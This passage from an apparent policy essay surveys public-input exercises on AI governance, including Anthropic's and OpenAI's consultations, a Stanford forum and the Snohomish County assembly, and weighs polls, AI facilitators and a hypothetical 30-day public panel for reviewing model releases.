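| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Anthropic | About 1,000 Americans | Rules for a chatbot | A research model, and one clause used to train a deployed model |
| Democratic inputs grants, 2023 | OpenAI | Ten teams, which recruited their own participants | Rules for how AI behaves | OpenAI formed a team to continue the work |
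| Collective alignment, 2025 | OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Which of several answers a model should give | Parts of OpenAI's rules for its models |
| Industry-Wide Forum, November 2025 | Six companies, with Stanford University | 503 people in the United States and India | How companies should design AI agents and people should use them | The companies received findings but announced no specific change |
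| Snohomish County civic assembly, spring 2026 | A US county council | 29 residents | How the county government should use AI | 35 recommendations went to the council |

All five fit Level 1. Ovadya and colleagues rate the Anthropic exercise as arguably Level 1 and put Meta's earlier public forums there too. In their accounts, the sponsors do not mention any release that was delayed, limited or cancelled as a result.

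Anthropic's exercise had the most direct effect on a model. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran it and kept editorial control, according to a 2023 report by the news site Democracy Technologies. Participants proposed and voted on principles using Polis, an online tool that maps where large groups agree. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) records that four people from the project and Anthropic then turned the public's statements into text for training.

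*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that the resulting model performed as well as or better than one trained on Anthropic's own rules, but it also describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Ovadya and colleagues think the exercise could have reached Level 2 if Anthropic had decided in advance how it would edit, accept or reject the public's principles. The exercise's success did not commit Anthropic to anything. The company published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, written by a small internal team with help from the model and some outside experts. Landemore points out that the public had no part in it.

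OpenAI paid ten teams $100,000 each to test methods of public input. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, but that agreement is possible on divisive subjects. One team's participants wrote guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that each won more than 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans alike. But in each of that team's sessions, majority voting overruled a few people who thought it was always wrong to stop an AI assistant answering certain questions. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have supported.

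OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public preferences with the company's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Participants ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 sensitive prompts, and an AI model ranked the same answers according to the Spec. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and differed most over political content, sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience.

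LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content and set aside other proposals as impractical or contrary to its principles. But participants never reviewed the Spec itself, and OpenAI did not ask them whether its proposed changes matched what they had meant. A follow-up project, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), recorded people's rankings and the values behind them. That makes it easier to spot when their views have been misread, but the project still dealt with how a model should answer, not whether to release it.

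Participants in the Stanford forum had much more help in forming a view. They received balanced briefing material, questioned experts and talked in small groups. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were wary of letting AI agents handle medical or financial tasks, but became more open to it if an agent had to get approval before a final step. A release decision needs this kind of conditional answer. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* summarises the same findings but does not name a product that Meta changed. Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft also took part, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not.

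In Snohomish County, Washington, by contrast, a public body asked the question. The organisers sent letters to thousands of residents and chose a representative group from those who replied, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* gives the number of members as 40, not 29. The members met for three weekends, received $500 each and voted by phone. Recommendations needed 80% support to pass, and those that did included keeping humans in charge of final decisions and creating an oversight board to classify the county's AI systems by risk.

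Before the assembly met, The Daily Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* reported that the council was expected to explain which proposals it would adopt and why. That is a stronger promise than the companies made. But members were dismayed to learn how many AI tools the county already used, including one that assists emergency call operators, and one member asked why they were there at all. A panel that first hears of a model after its release would have the same complaint.

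A citizens' assembly of 40 people in French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals on AI in November 2025, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a national citizens' assembly on the subject in June 2026.

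In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a global assembly on the speed of frontier AI development, a question closely related to release (Landemore, 2026). They compare AI developers to hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays in position. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag, but will chase a hare if the others seem likely to leave. Companies and governments might likewise slow down if they trusted their rivals to do the same. Landemore and Tang argue that such trust requires independent inspection and a witness that every side believes. The assembly might be more credible in Beijing than evaluators hired by American companies, but it would depend entirely on the inspectors for its information.

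### What a poll can add

Polls are quicker than assemblies and can reach far more people. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, observed in October that public demand for AI regulation had surged in recent months, citing a June Johns Hopkins University report that Americans strongly support it. But Frazier thinks polls show only broadly how people would judge particular proposals, and that who should regulate AI and how remains an open question.

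Two invented survey questions show why it is difficult to use public opinion in a release decision. Almost anyone can say yes to "Should companies test powerful AI models before release?" because it mentions no drawback. "Should a company delay a model for two months if it would help hospitals find security flaws but might also help attackers?" is closer to a real decision, but most people would have to answer it in seconds and without knowing how likely either outcome was. A large majority on the first question would be good evidence that people want testing, but a government could not use it to choose between federal reviews, private auditors and a power to block releases.

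In a deliberative poll, organisers survey people, let them hear evidence and talk to one another, and survey them again. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on automated decisions for Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The organisers also surveyed control groups of 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado who did not take part. Control groups show how far opinion would have moved without the discussion, for example because of the news. If support for a rule rose by 12 points among participants and 4 in the control group, the discussion would account for about 8 points.

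The result is an estimate of what the public would think if it had time to study the subject. It is more useful than a poll for choosing between detailed policies, but it has less political force because most voters have not studied the subject and may still disagree. The day-to-day changes that OpenAI's teams found are also a reason not to decide a release by snap poll, since answers given the day after an AI break-in could be very different from answers given a month later.

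### Time, secrecy and technical knowledge

Members of the Snohomish assembly worked more than 1,000 hours in total, or about 25 to 35 hours each, over two months. Recruiting them took even longer. OpenAI released major models four times between July and November 2026, so a process that convened a new assembly for each release would fall behind almost at once.

Ovadya and colleagues reply that democratic processes do not have to be slow, given enough investment in better methods. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* argues that randomly chosen panels can reconvene quickly, and that several could work in parallel, with one devoted to reviewing safety. This is plausible for a panel with trained members, but not in an emergency. In their guidance on choosing a level, Ovadya and colleagues treat an emergency as a reason to give the public less power. They make an exception for urgent decisions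 that recur, which a company can plan for, and most releases are decisions of this kind.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests a sensible division of labour. An assembly would decide in advance how much risk society should accept and what officials may do in an emergency. Specialists would diagnose incidents, officials would respond, and the assembly would later judge whether the officials had kept within the limits. In the case of the Fable 5 jailbreak, an assembly could have decided months earlier how long officials may keep a model offline without giving reasons, and it could have checked in July whether they had obeyed. It could not have assessed the jailbreak itself on a Friday evening in June.

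Secrecy is harder to deal with, because a hundred panel members are more likely than five executives to leak details of an unfixed flaw. Members could work from a summary that leaves out technical details. But whoever writes the summary would have a lot of influence over the decision, and outsiders could not check it until the details were safe to publish.

Technical difficulty is a weaker objection to public discussion than it may seem. In Snohomish, one group proposed that the county stop using any AI system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15% of the time, while others preferred 5%. People without technical training could take part in this argument about a threshold, and developers make the same kind of choice in their safety frameworks. The participants would have needed expert help to settle it well, because a 5% error rate might be tolerable in a system that summarises meetings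 but disastrous in one that handles emergency calls.

Ovadya and colleagues accept that non-experts should not make technical decisions, but argue that many decisions about AI depend on values. Still, panel members can weigh a risk only after someone has estimated it. The GPT-5.6 system card gave no such estimate, so a panel asked to approve that release would have had to guess the size of the risk, the most important fact in its decision.

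### Who takes part and who sets the question

People choose whether to accept an invitation, so inviting them at random does not produce a random group. Some of OpenAI's grant teams found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others. Organisers can balance a group by age, income or education, but balancing it by trust in technology companies is harder. OpenAI's later survey reached 19 countries but included only people who could read English, although a dangerous model would put everyone else at risk too.

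In a small group, chance can also decide whether a proposal passes. A Snohomish proposal to use AI as a tool for employees, not to replace whole departments, failed because it won 79% of the vote and needed 80%. If all 29 members voted, 23 supported it, one fewer than required. If 85% of the county's residents would support a proposal after hearing the evidence, a random group of 29 would still fall short of 80% about a quarter of the time, compared with about 7% of the time for a group of 100.

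Even a perfectly representative group can answer only the questions its organisers ask. Some Snohomish members wanted to discuss the environmental effects of data centres and felt that the facilitators kept steering them back to the set topic. They wrote their own list, which the organisers eventually added to the report as an appendix. A company that sets the topic can choose one that does not threaten its business, such as how polite a chatbot should be instead of when to release it.

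Critics call it "democracy washing" when an organisation consults the public to look accountable while keeping all the power. Ovadya told Democracy Technologies in 2023 that the biggest risk was "a permanent form of democracy washing", but also that companies needed time to learn how to use the results of public consultations. At the time, no company had promised to abide by those results. OpenAI has since made some changes in response to public input, so the consultations have had some effect. But Chwalisz's objection that companies set the agenda and treat the results as advice still holds.

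Jane Suiter, a political scientist who helped design Ireland's citizens' assembly, told the same site that an independent body should set the agenda and the questions. Stanford's Alice Siu, who helps run the forums with companies, argues in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025) that policymakers should create incentives for deliberation because "voluntary experiments aren't enough". Outsiders can judge how serious an exercise is partly by what the company commits to before it starts. If the company has named a date for its reply and the grounds on which it may refuse, outsiders can show later if it breaks its word.

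### AI as moderator and stand-in

AI could make public discussion cheaper by moderating small groups and by translating and summarising thousands of comments. Whether it also improves decisions seems to depend on the task. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups had to pick the correct candidate from several. 26 of 46 groups with an AI facilitator succeeded, compared with 15 of 46 without a facilitator.

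*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested AI facilitators on a task that, like a release decision, has no correct answer to check against. In groups of three, 879 participants had five minutes to discuss how to divide real money between charities. The facilitators did not increase agreement, but they shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, mainly because they felt it included everyone, although participation was no more equal than without one.

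The shifts appeared in an exploratory analysis of very short conversations, so an assembly that meets for several weekends might be harder to influence. But a shift of that size could have changed the result of the Snohomish vote that failed at 79%. A developer should not supply the moderator for a discussion of its own model.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested AI agents that each interview a person and then argue on that person's behalf. They asked 746 people to compare three ways of dividing a budget among AI safety priorities. Most preferred to join the discussion themselves. Being represented by an agent came second, and giving their views to a single AI that decided alone came last. On fairness, the agents closed 82% of the gap between the worst method and the best.

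In about 6,000 simulated discussions, agents told to write at length or cooperate less had more influence. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude also had more influence than those on rival models. People who know how to instruct an agent, or have access to a better one, could therefore get more than an equal say.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents representing people could also discuss private information that companies and governments cannot readily share, which might solve the problem of secrecy before a launch. But people could not tell whether their agent had represented them well, because they would not know what information it had seen.

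Summaries can distort a discussion too. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, gives the example of a transport plan that receives 10,000 comments, 200 of which raise a concern about one immigrant neighbourhood. An AI summary could put those 200 in a general category or omit them. Weinberg wants organisers to show participants how the system classified their comments and let them report mistakes. Models may also favour certain values. Landemore cites a comparison by The Economist in which some leading models were more secular or more individualist than any society in a survey of 88 countries.

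*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports using AI in public deliberation but accepts that the evidence comes from carefully designed settings and does not show that the tools work reliably elsewhere. For a decision as important as a release, it would be safer to use AI for translation and note-taking and leave the agenda, the final summary and the vote to people.

### An illustration: a standing panel in a 30-day review

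The following hypothetical design shows how a public panel might fit into a review of the same length as the one in the US executive order.

An independent public body picks 100 people by lottery, balanced by age, income, education and region. They serve for a year and spend their first three weekends learning how models, tests and safeguards work. They then write standing rules, such as one that gives hospitals and utilities early access to models with new hacking abilities.

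The panel meets automatically when a model crosses a named danger threshold for the first time. It does not review every release, because few people could give up two weekends every month or so. It decides whether the developer's release plan fits the standing rules and, if not, what should change. For example, it could ask for a longer first stage or a different group of early users.

| Day | What happens |
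|---|---|
| 1–10 | Testers examine the model while the panel's staff draft a short briefing without details that would help attackers |
| 11–13 | The developer, the testers and an outside critic correct the briefing, and each may add a page |
| 14–15 | The panel questions all three over a weekend |
| 16–20 | The testers answer the remaining questions in writing |
| 21–22 | The panel discusses the plan in small groups and votes |
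| 23 | The panel gives the developer its decision and reasons, and publishes them when the model is announced |
| 24–30 | The developer changes its plan or writes a refusal, which it must publish, on grounds fixed in advance |

This would combine the automatic start of Level 4 with the limited veto of Level 2. Paying 100 members at Snohomish's rate would cost about $33,000 for the two weekends. Staff, experts and a venue would add much more, but the total would still be small for a company that spends billions on AI.

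Ten days may be too short to test a model properly, so the panel would often have to rely on provisional results. It could approve access for a small group and ask to see the full results before general release. The executive order also gives the public no role in its review, so the agencies and the developer would have to agree to brief the panel, or Congress would have to require them to.

Six months after each release, the members would meet for one more day to compare the briefing with what had happened. If the developer had played down a risk, the members could tighten the standing rules before it released its next model.
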